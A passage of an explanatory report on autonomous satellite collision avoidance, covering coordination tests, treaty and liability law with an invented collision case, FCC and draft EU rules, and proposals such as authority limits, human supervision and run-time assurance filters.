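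One success shows that the system can work but provides almost no evidence of how reliable it is. A system that failed 19 times out of 20 would still have a 5 percent chance of passing a single trial. NASA's accounts don't mention tests of the harder cases, in which both satellites try to move at once, both operators refuse, or each waits for the other. NASA and SpaceX had also spent years designing the procedure together, whereas two operators unfamiliar with each other would have to rely on the service alone.

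Roger Hunter, who manages NASA's small spacecraft program, fairly described the test as the first demonstration of collaborative traffic management between two different types of spacecraft. If the method proves reliable, faster coordination would let operators wait longer before deciding. Benz said his team occasionally makes a maneuver that it would have found unnecessary if it could have waited.

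Starling has since tested other parts of autonomous avoidance. In 2025, its satellites used their star-tracking cameras to track nearby objects and ran new software that can plan maneuvers onboard, according to NASA (2025). SpaceNews reported that the mission would end in December 2026.

### How often operators need to exchange data

Starlink satellites are in almost constant contact with the ground, but many others are not. *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Under Communication Constraints* (Kim, Al-Husseini and colleagues, July 2026) examines how well two satellites can coordinate if they receive new information only when they pass over ground stations.

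Their model extends the Markov decision process described earlier to two satellites, neither of which always knows the full situation. It covers the last 24 hours before closest approach. At least every two hours, each satellite can wait, or speed up or slow down by half a meter per second. A planning program calculates in advance what each satellite should do in every situation it may encounter.

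The program gives both satellites one shared score. It subtracts 10,000 points if they pass within 1 kilometer of each other, and gradually less as the miss distance approaches 5 kilometers. Each burn costs 2 points. A separation d along the path of more than 5 kilometers costs

0.2 · (d − 5)² points,

because the satellites have to return to their normal positions afterward. At 7 kilometers the penalty is only 0.8 points, so another burn to correct it would not be worthwhile. At 10 kilometers it is 5 points, and a correcting burn may be. The best plans therefore separate the satellites by a little more than 5 kilometers with few burns.

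Kim and colleagues tested 52 simulated conjunctions, with 200 runs of each. They considered a miss distance between 4 and 7 kilometers ideal.

| When satellites get shared updates | Average number of updates | Runs with an ideal miss distance | Average miss distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every decision | 27.2 | 60% | 6.95 km |
| After ground contacts | 19.4 | 61% | 6.95 km |
| Never after the start | 0 | 28% | 7.94 km |

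Updating only after ground contacts was as effective as updating at every decision and required 28.5 percent fewer exchanges. Even without any updates, the satellites never came within 1 kilometer of each other, but they moved farther than necessary more often.

This does not mean that autonomous satellites can safely do without coordination. Even in the runs without updates, the program had planned for both satellites together, so each one's instructions accounted for the other's likely actions. A and B in the earlier example had no common plan. Closer to that example, Kim and colleagues also tested simple rules under which each satellite chose its maneuver independently. Only 17 to 25 percent of those runs ended in the ideal range, mostly because the satellites moved too far.

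The team also studied two conjunctions in more detail by removing updates one at a time and checking whether the plan became worse. Updates long before a maneuver were usually unnecessary, but those around the time of the burn were needed. This result comes from only two cases, but it makes sense because the time around the burn is when a satellite most needs to know whether the other has moved. A one-minute screening service would also have its greatest advantage over the military's eight-hour cycle at that time.

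The model makes coordination easier than it is in practice. Both satellites try to improve the same score, while real operators each want to save their own fuel. Information passes between them without delay, and both use the same six ground stations, which allow an exchange about every 75 minutes. A small operator with one or two stations could have much longer gaps. The maneuvers are also unusually strong. By the formula given earlier, a burn of half a meter per second 12 hours before the encounter shifts a satellite by about 65 kilometers, and the satellite would need a second burn to stop drifting. The model uses miss distance, and Kim and colleagues want to add collision probability later.

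Satellites could also coordinate by radio without going through the ground. Angelini (2026) describes a proposed device, OB-ASTRA, that would assess a conjunction, draft a maneuver and coordinate it with the other spacecraft. It weighs 1.6 kilograms and typically uses 4.4 watts, so it could fit on a small satellite. The other spacecraft would need a compatible radio, and the two would have to come within range early enough to agree on a plan.

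### Who uses SpaceX's screening service

Newman and Hejduk expected SpaceX to keep the service running after the experiment and open it to any operator. SpaceX has since done much of this. Its traffic management platform appears to have grown out of the Starling service. By January 2026, more than a dozen outside operators were in a closed test of the platform, which now also carries Stargaze's data. According to SmallSat News (2026), the platform builds on a research agreement between SpaceX and the US government to develop automated collision avoidance for commercial fleets. Participating operators submit their own ephemerides, including precise GPS positions.

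SpaceX's January announcement does not name the operators, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has satellites that steer themselves. It describes sharing ephemerides and screening them within minutes, but does not mention a way for operators to claim or refuse a conjunction, or a public record of these decisions. If the platform lacks these features, operators can find a conflict quickly but still have to agree separately on who moves.

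Another open question is who should run such a service. Newman and Hejduk suggested a single computer center, perhaps in a neutral country, that would record what operators decide without imposing rules on them. They also thought the Department of Commerce could take over the service through TraCSS. But the Trump administration tried to end TraCSS in its 2026 budget request, as Breaking Defense reported, and the program was still a pilot late that year. For now, operators who want to coordinate with Starlink through this platform depend on a service run by Starlink's owner.

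## Treaties, liability and licenses when no person approves a maneuver

The main space treaties date from 1967 and 1972, long before satellites planned their own avoidance maneuvers, and contain no rule on whether a person must approve one. They make governments responsible for what their companies do in orbit. If an autonomous maneuver caused a collision, one government would normally claim compensation from another and have to show that somebody was at fault. Licenses and national laws add duties to report and share data, but no binding rule determines which of two satellites must give way.

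### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, in force since October 1967, makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies (United Nations, 2002). A company needs "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state, which for Starlink is the United States, acting through the FCC.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it in orbit. "Control" here most naturally means legal authority, so a state would keep it even when software fires the thrusters.

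Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" to the interests of other states. A state must consult the others first if it has reason to believe that a planned activity could cause them harmful interference, and a state that fears interference can ask for consultations. Governments could consult about the rules Starlink's software follows, though not about each of its more than 1,000 daily maneuvers. In its 2021 note about Tiangong, China relied instead on Article V, which requires states to report dangers to astronauts.

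### Liability on Earth and in orbit

Article VII makes a launching state liable for damage that its space objects cause on Earth, in the air or in space. The encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* notes that the article does not mention fault and that its connection to Article VI is unclear. The 1972 Liability Convention supplied the missing detail.

The Liability Convention makes the launching state absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. If a piece of an autonomous satellite fell on a house, the homeowner's government would only have to show where the piece came from and what damage it did, regardless of who or what had approved the satellite's last maneuver.

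Under the Liability Convention, a launching state is liable for damage to another state's satellite in orbit only if the damage is due to its own fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. The convention does not define fault.

A launching state is one that launches an object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility, so one satellite can have several. If a foreign company's satellite and a Starlink satellite both went up from Florida, the United States would be a launching state of both. The fault rule would fit a collision between them badly, because it assumes two different launching states. The convention also excludes damage to a launching state's own nationals, so two American companies would have to settle a collision under American law.

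Governments present claims through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. If they have not settled after another year, either government can demand a three-member commission. The commission's award is binding only if both governments have agreed that it will be. Otherwise, it is a recommendation. A company can instead sue in the launching state's courts, but its government cannot then claim for the same damage under the convention.

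### An invented collision

Suppose the survey satellite now belongs to a French company that launched it from French Guiana. At 8 a.m. on Thursday, the company publishes an ephemeris. At 8 p.m., the satellite makes a routine burn of one centimeter per second that the ephemeris leaves out, and nobody publishes an updated ephemeris.

Early on Friday, an American internet satellite, launched from Florida, has to avoid a rocket fragment. Its software, following rules the operator approved, chooses a burn, checks the new path against the French ephemeris and calculates that the two satellites will miss each other by 900 meters at 8 a.m. But the survey satellite has drifted about 1,300 meters along its path in the twelve hours since its own burn. The two paths cross at a right angle, so the drift closes the gap and the satellites collide.

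France claims compensation from the United States. The American operator's best defense is that the ephemeris was less than a day old, within the daily interval that NASA recommends, and that nothing in it showed it was wrong. The operator can also argue that the software followed approved rules, but this defense is weaker because the software may have worked as designed and the design may be at fault. An interviewee in Kratos' *Beyond Do No Harm* argues for judging autonomous systems by how well people designed, certified and monitored them. Under that approach, each party would answer for what it controlled and knew.

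Any such operator knows that published paths can be wrong, as SpaceX's complaints to the FCC show. NASA warns, in advice included in an FCC license file, that independent autonomous systems could "coincidentally select a dangerous combination of mitigations." France would have a much stronger case if the software had relied on a five-day-old file, or had ignored radar data showing that the survey satellite had left its published path.

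The lack of human approval would probably not count as fault by itself. The convention requires the damage to be due to the fault, and an engineer approving the burn on Friday morning would have seen the same file and the same 900 meters. France would have to show that a careful reviewer would have found out more, perhaps by calling the survey company. It could then argue that the operator was negligent to remove the reviewer without giving the software an equivalent check.

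The software supplier might be at fault if its program misread a time stamp or left out a check that the operator had ordered. The convention allows claims only against states, so France would claim against the United States, not the supplier, for the operator's failure to test the program. The operator could try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract.

Chatzipanagiotis (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, warns that the behavior of learned software is largely unpredictable even to someone who knows all its initial programming. With fixed rules like Starlink's, engineers can rerun the program on the same data to see which rule produced a burn. An operator that let a learned model fire the thrusters would find a burn harder to explain, and a court might ask why the operator had not used a separate program to limit the model's choices.

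On these facts, the French company looks most at fault. It alone knew about Thursday's burn, and NASA publicly advises operators to include planned maneuvers in the ephemeris. That advice does not bind a French company, but it is evidence of what a careful operator does. The United States could cite it to resist the French claim and to bring its own claim for the lost internet satellite.

France could also accuse the American government itself of fault, for instance if the FCC had licensed the fleet without asking how its software handles outdated paths. That accusation would matter most if the operator had done everything its license required. In *AI in orbit*, the law firm Taylor Wessing argues that a state that cannot meaningfully supervise an opaque system is less able to prevent fault, and that a claimant will struggle to prove fault. But a licensing state is not always a launching state.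 If a company buys a satellite already in orbit, its government may be responsible for supervising the satellite under Article VI without being liable under the convention.

Suppose debris from the collision then destroys a Japanese satellite worth $100 million. If Japan can prove that either side was at fault, it can demand the full sum from the government responsible for that side. If both were at fault, it can demand the full sum from either government. The two governments then divide the cost according to their fault, or equally if nobody can establish the shares. If the United States could prove that its side was only a quarter at fault, it would pay $25 million instead of $50 million. Good records of what data the software had, and when, could help prove this and so save a government a lot of money.

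*New Avenues of Space Sustainability* (2026) goes further and calls fault-based liability in space nearly inoperative, because nobody can prove which object and operator were at fault without reliable tracking before the collision. That objection is strongest for small debris. After a collision between two working satellites, the operators would be known. The missing evidence would be software logs and internal messages, which the convention does not oblige the two companies to hand over.

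### Does supervision require a person to approve each maneuver?

Legal scholars disagree about how much human involvement Article VI demands. Martin and Freeland hold that states must authorize and continuously supervise private activities even when AI carries them out, and that people will have to intervene beyond the initial programming. In Kratos' *Constellations Podcast Episode 239*, Jesus Bernal argues that continuing supervision made sense when a person checked in regularly, but fails when thousands of satellites make decisions faster than anyone could review them. He thinks the system of state liability still works. In *Space Liability*, Ioana Bratu asks whether the existing rules are sufficient as human control declines, but leaves the question open.

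The treaty's wording does not support a duty for a person to approve every maneuver. Article VI requires *the state* to supervise the company's activities. When OneWeb's engineers approved a burn in 2021, no government official approved it, and nobody suggested that this broke the treaty. Approval by an employee is a company's internal safeguard, so it does not replace supervision by the state, and its absence does not prove that the state has failed to supervise.

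Still, "continuing" supervision must mean more than granting a license once. A state could meet the requirement by reviewing changes to the software, demanding reports and keeping the power to stop a fleet whose software goes wrong. Such supervision is compatible with Martin and Freeland's position, since people at SpaceX still set the thresholds and handle exceptions. Bernal's criticism applies to a state that relies on occasional summaries. SpaceX has repeatedly changed its maneuver threshold, and a regulator that reads only half-yearly reports may learn of a change months after it takes effect.

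### What the FCC requires

SpaceX offered to send the FCC half-yearly reports, which it describes as "voluntary commitments." The FCC then made the reports a condition of its 2021 and 2022 license orders, so the company can't just stop filing them.

The FCC asks operators how many conjunctions they had, how many led to a maneuver or to coordination with another operator, and what difficulties arose. The request is the same whether or not a person approved the maneuver. It doesn't include logs of individual decisions or require a way for people to override the software.

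The reports still give outsiders their best view of an autonomous fleet. SpaceX wants the FCC to require the same reports from all operators, including companies that license their satellites abroad but sell services in the United States. It also encourages regulators to check the quality of the ephemerides that operators publish. SpaceX has an interest in these changes because the current rules expose its record but not its competitors', but regulators would need both the reports and the checks to compare fleets.

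Under the FCC's wider rules on orbital debris, revised in 2020, applicants must disclose how maneuverable their satellites are and how they plan to share ephemerides and planned maneuvers. They must also certify that they will assess the risk after a collision warning and reduce it if necessary. These steps include contacting the other operator and sharing data where appropriate. The certification does not specify whether a person or a program must assess the risk. The FCC proposed a general rewrite of its satellite rules in October 2025, so newer licenses may use different wording.

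### The proposed EU Space Act

The European Commission proposed more detailed rules in the EU Space Act in June 2025, but the act was not yet law in December 2026. In May 2026, member states thought a compromise text was moving in the right direction but saw open questions about its scope and governance, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). On November 19, the European Parliament's industry committee backed its own version by 72 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions, and supported opening negotiations with member states, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). Member states have since rejected another draft, SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026) reports.

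The Council of the European Union's compromise text of March 30, *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026), shows what the rules might look like. Operators would have to send ephemerides and covariances to the EU's collision avoidance service, produce daily forecasts that include maneuvers, and report without delay any planned change that could affect the collision risk. In the invented case, the French company would probably have broken the last rule by not reporting its burn, making its fault much easier to prove.

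The draft would require operators of 100 or more satellites to design and run their satellites so that automated processes can be part of collision avoidance. A spacecraft that approaches another to repair or refuel it would have to be able to trigger an avoidance maneuver by itself. The table compares this draft with the other texts.

| Text | Automated maneuvers | Human override | Decision logs | Sharing planned maneuvers |
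|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only consultation about harmful interference |
| Liability Convention | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| FCC's request for conjunction reports from SpaceX | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Totals only | Not mentioned |
| FCC's 2020 debris rules | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Applicants disclose their plans |
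| EU draft, March 2026: collision avoidance, constellations and servicing | Required as a capability for large fleets and servicing craft | Ground command to cancel, as one option for servicing craft | Not mentioned, but operators report their response to serious alerts | Required |

Under the draft, when two satellites that can maneuver face a serious conjunction, any avoidance maneuver must give the greatest weight to protecting crewed spacecraft, reduce the risk to no more than a tenth of the alert threshold, and avoid creating unreasonable new risks. If both operators are registered with the EU service, they first try to agree on what to do. If they can't agree within a "reasonable period," the service recommends a solution.

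The law firm E+H, in *Sustainability in Orbit*, calls this the first binding "rules of the road" for orbit under EU law. That is partly right. The principles would be binding, but the service only recommends who should do what, and the draft leaves the criteria for priority to standards that European bodies have yet to write. E+H also notes that the procedure depends on reaching operators outside the system, which was the difficulty in several of Starlink's encounters.

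The procedure also works better when people decide on maneuvers than when satellites do so autonomously. A Starlink satellite could plan and complete a maneuver while the operators were still trying to agree. But most Starlink maneuvers would never trigger the procedure. Operators and the EU service would agree on the threshold for an alert, and if they chose the usual collision probability of 1 in 10,000, a fleet that acts at 3 in 10 million would normally have dealt with the risk long before.

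### French and British law

France's Space Operations Act of 2008 makes the operator alone liable to third parties, regardless of fault for damage on the ground but only if at fault for damage in orbit. Officials can give an operator instructions at any time to protect people and property. A separate technical regulation, revised in 2024, contains the detailed safety requirements.

In Britain, the Outer Space Act of 1986 and the Space Industry Act of 2018 require license holders to indemnify the government against claims. Under the 1986 act, the government can also order operators to stop the activity if they break their license conditions. Neither the 1986 act nor the French one mentions automated maneuvers, human overrides, decision logs or the sharing of maneuver plans.

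These powers let a state override an operator, but seldom in time to stop a particular maneuver, because an official would have to learn of the plan, understand the danger and reach the company within hours. They are more useful for making an operator stop using its fleet's software after a first bad maneuver.

### No binding right of way

Ships have binding rules on which vessel must give way. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) analyzes a hypothetical collision in which an autonomous ship loses its link to shore, its collision avoidance software fails, and members of another vessel's crew die. That crew had expected the ship to follow the international collision regulations. To begin deciding who was at fault, investigators could compare the ship's course with the one the regulations required.

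They would have no such starting point in orbit. The Council's draft acknowledges that only non-binding UN guidelines, not international legislation, address the risk of collision. The industry principle that a passing satellite gives way is voluntary, and the agreement between NASA and SpaceX covers only their own spacecraft. In the invented collision, neither satellite had a legal duty to yield, so the claims would depend on who had shared and checked the data.

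At the 2022 meeting on automated avoidance, the Maui Economic Development Board and the Aerospace Corporation recorded one possible order of priority. Crewed spacecraft would come first, followed by working satellites that cannot maneuver, working satellites that can, satellites climbing to their orbits, and satellites at the end of their lives. This order would decide priority in many encounters, but it would have ranked the internet satellite and the survey satellite equally, because both were working and able to maneuver.

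## Proposals to limit what a spacecraft may decide

The space treaties and the FCC's rules don't specify which maneuvers need a person's approval, so operators decide for themselves how much freedom to give a satellite's software. Few experts want that freedom to be unlimited. Newman and Hejduk call it "irresponsible" to let a satellite maneuver without first screening its new path. But having a person approve every maneuver takes time and, for a fleet as busy as Starlink, a large staff. Several proposals fall between unlimited freedom and human approval of every maneuver.

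### NASA: announce the plan and keep the power to stop it

NASA wants operators to settle the first limits before launch. In its August 2026 handbook, it asks them to tell the US military whether a satellite will maneuver autonomously. If so, they should explain how much controllers will know about each maneuver beforehand, what data controllers will receive before and after it, and whether they can override it. The military can then judge how much to trust the operator's ephemerides and whether calling the operator could still change a maneuver.

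NASA accepts that software may plan and carry out maneuvers once a satellite is in orbit. It asks operators to announce each maneuver publicly in time for screening and to fly it as announced unless safety requires a change. It also says operators should be able to pause or abort any maneuver from the ground, and to suspend automatic avoidance while another operator moves. OneWeb asked SpaceX for such a suspension in 2021.

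The survey satellite's burn was planned for 2 a.m. on Friday. Under the advice on timing, autonomous software would have had to publish the plan by 10 a.m. on Thursday to allow 16 hours for the military's screening, before that evening's tracking showed whether the burn was necessary. A service that screens within minutes would remove most of this problem. NASA still describes such a service as a future development, although SpaceX had built one by March 2025. The handbook's list of changes includes no revision to this advice, which probably dates from 2023 or earlier.

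The advice to keep to the plan also leaves open whether operators should cancel a burn when better tracking shows that the danger has passed. Canceling saves fuel but isn't strictly necessary for safety, and NASA's own teams do it routinely. The sensible solution is to treat a cancellation like a failed burn, after which NASA asks operators to submit a new ephemeris quickly.

Existing designs only partly follow the advice. ABACO can change a maneuver after operators have reviewed it, and nobody on the ground can stop a maneuver that mOCAS has designed onboard. Starlink satellites usually move too soon for the military's screening cycle.

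### Oktenli: separate the estimate from the permission

NASA's advice covers how to announce and stop a maneuver, but not which maneuvers software should be allowed to start. *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026) makes a proposal about this. The proposal, published in September, is one author's opinion, not an industry standard or a tested system.

Oktenli divides collision avoidance into three layers. The evidence layer estimates where the objects will be and how uncertain that is. The decision layer compares possible responses, including their timing, their drawbacks for the mission and the risk that remains. The authority layer determines which kinds of maneuver the software may start, under what conditions, and who can veto them or withdraw permission.

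A simple automated system does not separate these layers, because the satellite moves whenever the collision probability exceeds the maneuver threshold. An engineer who lowers the threshold to be more cautious may not notice that this also permits the software to move the satellite more often. Oktenli cites an earlier essay on the same problem, *Decisions without deciders* in The Space Review, which describes military space systems whose software acts in milliseconds on rules that people wrote months before.

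Oktenli proposes that operators authorize small, reversible adjustments in advance, because requiring a person to approve each one could itself be dangerous in a large fleet. Larger moves, moves near protected regions and cases where another operator's intentions are unclear would need stronger evidence, coordination or a person's approval.

The most distinctive part of the proposal is "authority contraction," which reduces what the software may do when data get old, uncertainty grows, models give conflicting results or operators can't reach each other. The software may still monitor the conjunction, request more tracking, prepare options and carry out the safest response that people have already authorized for poor data. Its authority doesn't expand just because time is running out.

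### Three invented cases

An operator has to turn these principles into numbers. Suppose the survey satellite's software may make a burn by itself if the burn changes the velocity by no more than two centimeters per second, the tracking data are less than a day old, the other object cannot maneuver, and the new path has passed screening.

**Well-tracked debris.** The rocket fragment meets the conditions. When Thursday's tracking raises the collision probability to 1.6 in 100, the software makes the one-centimeter-per-second burn at 2 a.m. and informs the team. By noon the satellite is about 1,080 meters behind its scheduled position. Returning to that position over the next ten hours takes another three centimeters per second of burns, so reversing even this small move uses more fuel.

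Now suppose the other object is a working satellite that can maneuver. Its latest ephemeris is three days old, its operator doesn't answer, and the calculated collision probability is 1 in 1,000. The software loses its general permission to maneuver. It requests new tracking, prepares several burns and alerts the engineer on call, who can choose any of the burns. If nobody responds, the software can use only the fallback that its own operator has authorized for such cases.

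A right-of-way rule would help here, because the software could at least determine whether its spacecraft was supposed to move. Borowitz and colleagues simulated several such rules with a recent catalog of objects. The choice of rule affected both efficiency and who had to maneuver. A rule requiring the less massive satellite to move distributed the maneuvering more evenly.

Years later, the retired survey satellite is descending past the International Space Station, and the probability of a collision is 3 in 100,000. That is below the satellite's maneuver threshold of 1 in 10,000, but high enough for the station's flight rules to call for a maneuver. Under Oktenli's proposal, the software should not move the satellite by itself, even with excellent data. The station's controllers in Houston may already be planning around the satellite's published path, so the operator should call them and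 keep the satellite on that path unless both sides agree otherwise. A Starlink satellite would need to move by default, because SpaceX has promised NASA that its satellites will do the maneuvering.

### When time is running out

One objection is that a satellite may most need to move when its data are poor and little time is left. Most of the recent cases in which Starlink satellites failed to bring the collision risk down to the target level involved inconsistent tracking or an outage of the military's website. The late-2025 encounter, in which the other operator shared no ephemeris, would also have met Oktenli's conditions for reducing a spacecraft's authority. A rule that simply blocked maneuvers in such cases would leave satellites on dangerous paths.

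Oktenli's answer is the fallback response, so everything depends on what operators put in it. Staying on course is not always the cautious choice. Suppose the collision probability is 1 in 1,000 if neither satellite moves or if both make matching moves, and negligible if only one moves. If m is the chance that the other satellite makes a matching move, then

risk of staying = (1 − m)/1,000, and risk of moving = m/1,000.

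Moving is safer whenever m is less than one half. If the silent operator in the second case has a one-in-five chance of making a matching move, the risk is 8 in 10,000 for staying and 2 in 10,000 for moving. With the crewed station, m is high because the flight rules tell controllers to move, so the satellite should stay. The calculation assumes that the original estimate is roughly right. If the data are too poor to show which direction leads away from the other satellite, a small burn may achieve nothing.

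The size limit is also a problem because burns made late or with more uncertain data have to be stronger. A satellite limited to two centimeters per second can shift 1,000 meters along its path only if it burns at least 4 hours and 40 minutes ahead, by the formula given earlier. In the second case, permission to make such a burn becomes useless at about 7:20 on Friday morning. If the operator lowers the limit to one centimeter per second because the data are old, the deadline moves up to about 2:45.

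Authority contraction can therefore work only if the fallback has a deadline. The operator could give the engineer until 7 a.m. to respond and have the software make the fallback burn if nobody does. Alternatively, the operator could authorize a stronger burn for emergencies, which goes against the idea of narrowing the software's authority but may be safer.

Legal rules could discourage operators from including such a burn. The interviewee in Kratos' article proposes that people register and certify in advance what a system may do. Actions within those limits would be valid without real-time approval. Any action outside them would create liability, even if it was beneficial. An operator could therefore face legal trouble for a burn that prevented a collision but slightly exceeded the limit, so the certified limits would have to include realistic emergencies.

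### The argument over human approval

Participants at the 2022 policy meeting organized by the Maui Economic Development Board and the Aerospace Corporation widely regarded automated avoidance as necessary, but concluded that it "cannot be fully autonomous, all the time" because warnings can be inconsistent. They described software handling debris by itself, with a person still involved when two satellites that can maneuver approach each other.

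Starling's project manager, Howard Cannon, took the opposite view two months later. "You can't have humans in the loop," he told SpaceNews, because all of this would have to be automatic in future. Moriba Jah, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, agreed, arguing that the infrastructure of the time did not let satellites send data to the ground, wait for a calculation and receive commands fast enough.

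Jah's argument is weaker for fleets in constant contact with the ground. It also applies as much to ground computers as to people, yet Starling's satellites were designed to get clearance from ground software before each maneuver. Cannon's argument about scale is stronger, because even the compromise from the policy meeting would create a lot of work. Starlink satellites maneuver about 74 times a day just to avoid the ten satellites at the top of their list. If all ten could maneuver and each encounter took ten minutes, people would spend about 12 hours a day on these encounters alone.

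Supporters of human approval also have to show that people judge difficult cases well. In *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*, Ravi, Frueh and colleagues (2025) gave six analysts from five organizations the same 30 conjunctions, adapted from ESA's 2019 competition to be riskier and harder. Many were close to the usual threshold or showed erratic trends. The analysts had to decide at least a day and a half before closest approach.

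| Analyst | Chose to maneuver | Chose not to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 | 9 | 21 |
| 3 | 14 | 16 |
| 4 | 11 | 19 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 1 | 29 |

All six analysts agreed on only three cases. Some wanted to see a stable trend before they chose to maneuver, while others chose to maneuver as soon as the risk jumped. Analysts 3 and 4 agreed on 37 percent of the cases. If each had kept their own number of "maneuver" decisions but picked the cases at random, they would have agreed on about 51 percent. Analysts 5 and 6 agreed on 87 percent, but random picks would have produced about 81 percent, because both rarely chose to maneuver.

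These results weaken the claim that inconsistent warnings need human judgment, since the answer depended heavily on which analyst gave it. The cases had no known right answers, so the results don't show that the analysts judged badly. Ravi and colleagues also told the analysts to assume that the other object could not maneuver and that the avoidance burn could not be combined with a scheduled one. These assumptions ruled out negotiating with another operator and rearranging the mission's schedule, both of which people do well.

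The five organizations mostly favored automating the decision. All five thought it would be useful, four of them as soon as possible and one later. Three considered it possible, and two thought software might serve as a filter or second opinion. Two of the five have no analyst on call around the clock, so a rule requiring human approval could leave their satellites without a decision at night.

Ravi and colleagues also trained a neural network on simulated conjunctions, and it scored 88 percent on F1, a measure that combines missed dangers and false alarms. But half of the simulated conjunctions were collisions, while almost no real ones are. In real use, the same network would therefore produce far more false alarms for every real danger it caught.

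### Can a supervisor notice a bad maneuver?

If people only supervise, they have to notice when the software is wrong. There is little evidence on how well satellite operators do this, and much of it comes from other fields. Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues (2025), in *Human Factors for Space Operators*, draw on research about air traffic controllers, who also keep watch around the clock. They warn that people who move from making decisions to monitoring a system have less contact with the safety data, so complacency becomes a new risk.

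Monotonous and partly automated tasks also cause more mental fatigue than demanding ones. During the Second World War, radar operators became less likely to detect a signal the longer they had been on watch. Alertness is particularly low between about three and five in the morning, and the deadline in the second invented case falls shortly after that. Stilwell and colleagues point out that international guidelines for space operations set no common standard for managing fatigue.

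This kind of supervision would be hard because the software rarely fails. Starlink's 22 reported failures amount to one in about 9,400 maneuvers, or one every eight days across all shifts. Someone watching every maneuver would almost always see the software succeed, and would have good reason to stop checking carefully. Supervisors should therefore get alarms for unusual cases instead of watching routine ones, but an alarm helps only if its designers foresaw the problem.

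Research on drones gives a rough idea of the workload. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one experienced operator could monitor the condition of up to 15 drones but control no more than three. Earlier studies had found that an operator could control four or five when software proposed actions for approval. The number rose sharply only when the software acted unless the operator objected. Satellites need much less constant attention than drones, so these figures do not apply directly, but they support the case for letting operators veto maneuvers instead of requiring them to approve each one.

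A veto can fail because people who rarely make a decision lose practice. In laboratory experiments on other supervisory tasks, automated aids improved performance and reduced workload. But people who had used the most automated aid had trouble when they had to work manually again, and people relied too much on the aids at every level of automation. Training supervisors on simulated conjunctions, as ESA does with its analysts, could help. A fleet operator could also insert simulated bad maneuvers into the supervisors' normal work and measure how many they catch.

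People can also review decisions afterward. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* proposes that military satellites record every autonomous decision in a tamper-proof log for commanders to audit later. The essay argues that signal delay makes human control impossible, which is wrong for satellites near Earth. A radio signal reaches geostationary orbit in about an eighth of a second, and the delay comes from people and procedures. Logs would be useful for civilian fleets too. Engineers could find a faulty rule after one bad maneuver and correct it before the software repeats the mistake across thousands of satellites.

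### Run-time assurance: a separate program checks each command

A second program can check a spacecraft's commands far faster than a person can. In run-time assurance, this program is a safety filter between the main controller and the thrusters. It either passes a command on unchanged or alters it to keep the spacecraft within set limits. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed such filters for satellites that inspect or service other satellites. Learned controllers flew the satellites in simulation, and a person supervised on the loop.

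Engineers express each limit as a function h of the satellite's state that must not fall below zero. For a minimum separation of 100 meters, h could be the current distance in meters minus 100. The simplest filter predicts where a command would take the satellite. It allows the command if the satellite would stay within its limits, and otherwise switches to a tested backup controller. Safe mode, which most spacecraft already have, is a crude version of this.

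A more refined filter makes the smallest change that keeps the command safe. If u* is the command the controller wants, the filter chooses the u that minimizes

‖u − u*‖², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is zero at the limit and increases with h. The condition lets the satellite approach a limit, but ever more slowly. Suppose α(h) is 0.01h per second and, for simplicity, the controller can set the closing speed directly. At a distance of 300 meters, the satellite may approach at up to 2 meters per second. At 150 meters, the maximum is 0.5, so if the controller asks for 1 meter per second, the filter cuts it in half. At 100 meters, the satellite cannot get any closer.

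The laboratory's system could enforce 14 limits at once, including limits on separation, fuel, temperature and battery charge. The filter works the same way whether the command comes from a neural network, conventional software or a person, so it could also catch a controller's typing error. An operator could use it to enforce Oktenli's authority layer, for instance by capping the size of a burn or keeping a satellite out of the zone around a space station.

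Like a human reviewer with the same data, the filter could approve a burn based on an outdated ephemeris. It is also harder to use for collision avoidance than for inspections. A satellite inspecting another can often retreat to an orbit that circles its target safely without using fuel. A satellite on a collision course has no such fallback, because blocking its burn may be the most dangerous option.

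The filter can also affect how a controller learns. Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues found that controllers trained with a filter could come to depend on it, flying into risky situations that the filter then had to correct. Penalizing each intervention during training helps prevent this. This matters because supervisors can use the prototype interface to change limits, rank them and switch some off. If a supervisor switched off a limit, a controller that had never learned to stay within it without the filter could exceed it.

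Supervisors can also choose among trained controllers and override them with prepared commands. The program also plans to add a timeline showing when and why the filter intervened. The design follows established advice on building appropriate trust, but detailed analysis of the interface's effectiveness was left to later work. The program therefore doesn't show whether supervisors would recognize a bad decision or override a good one.

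*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, October 2026) describes a "trust gap" in which operators don't trust autonomous systems because they have had too little testing, and won't let them be tested because they don't trust them. It proposes testing in stages, from simulation, through real flight processors and hardware, to orbit. At every stage, the software's decisions affect what happens next, whereas traditional tests often replay recorded data. In flight, a monitoring program checks for signs inside the software's neural network that its performance is about to deteriorate, and a safety filter enforces the safety limits.

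They demonstrated the method with a learned controller that turns a satellite, and tested it in orbit. A mistake by this kind of controller can point the solar panels or antenna the wrong way, which operators can usually manage. A mistake by a controller that changes the satellite's path is more dangerous, so success at turning a satellite is only an early step toward trusting learned software with avoidance maneuvers.
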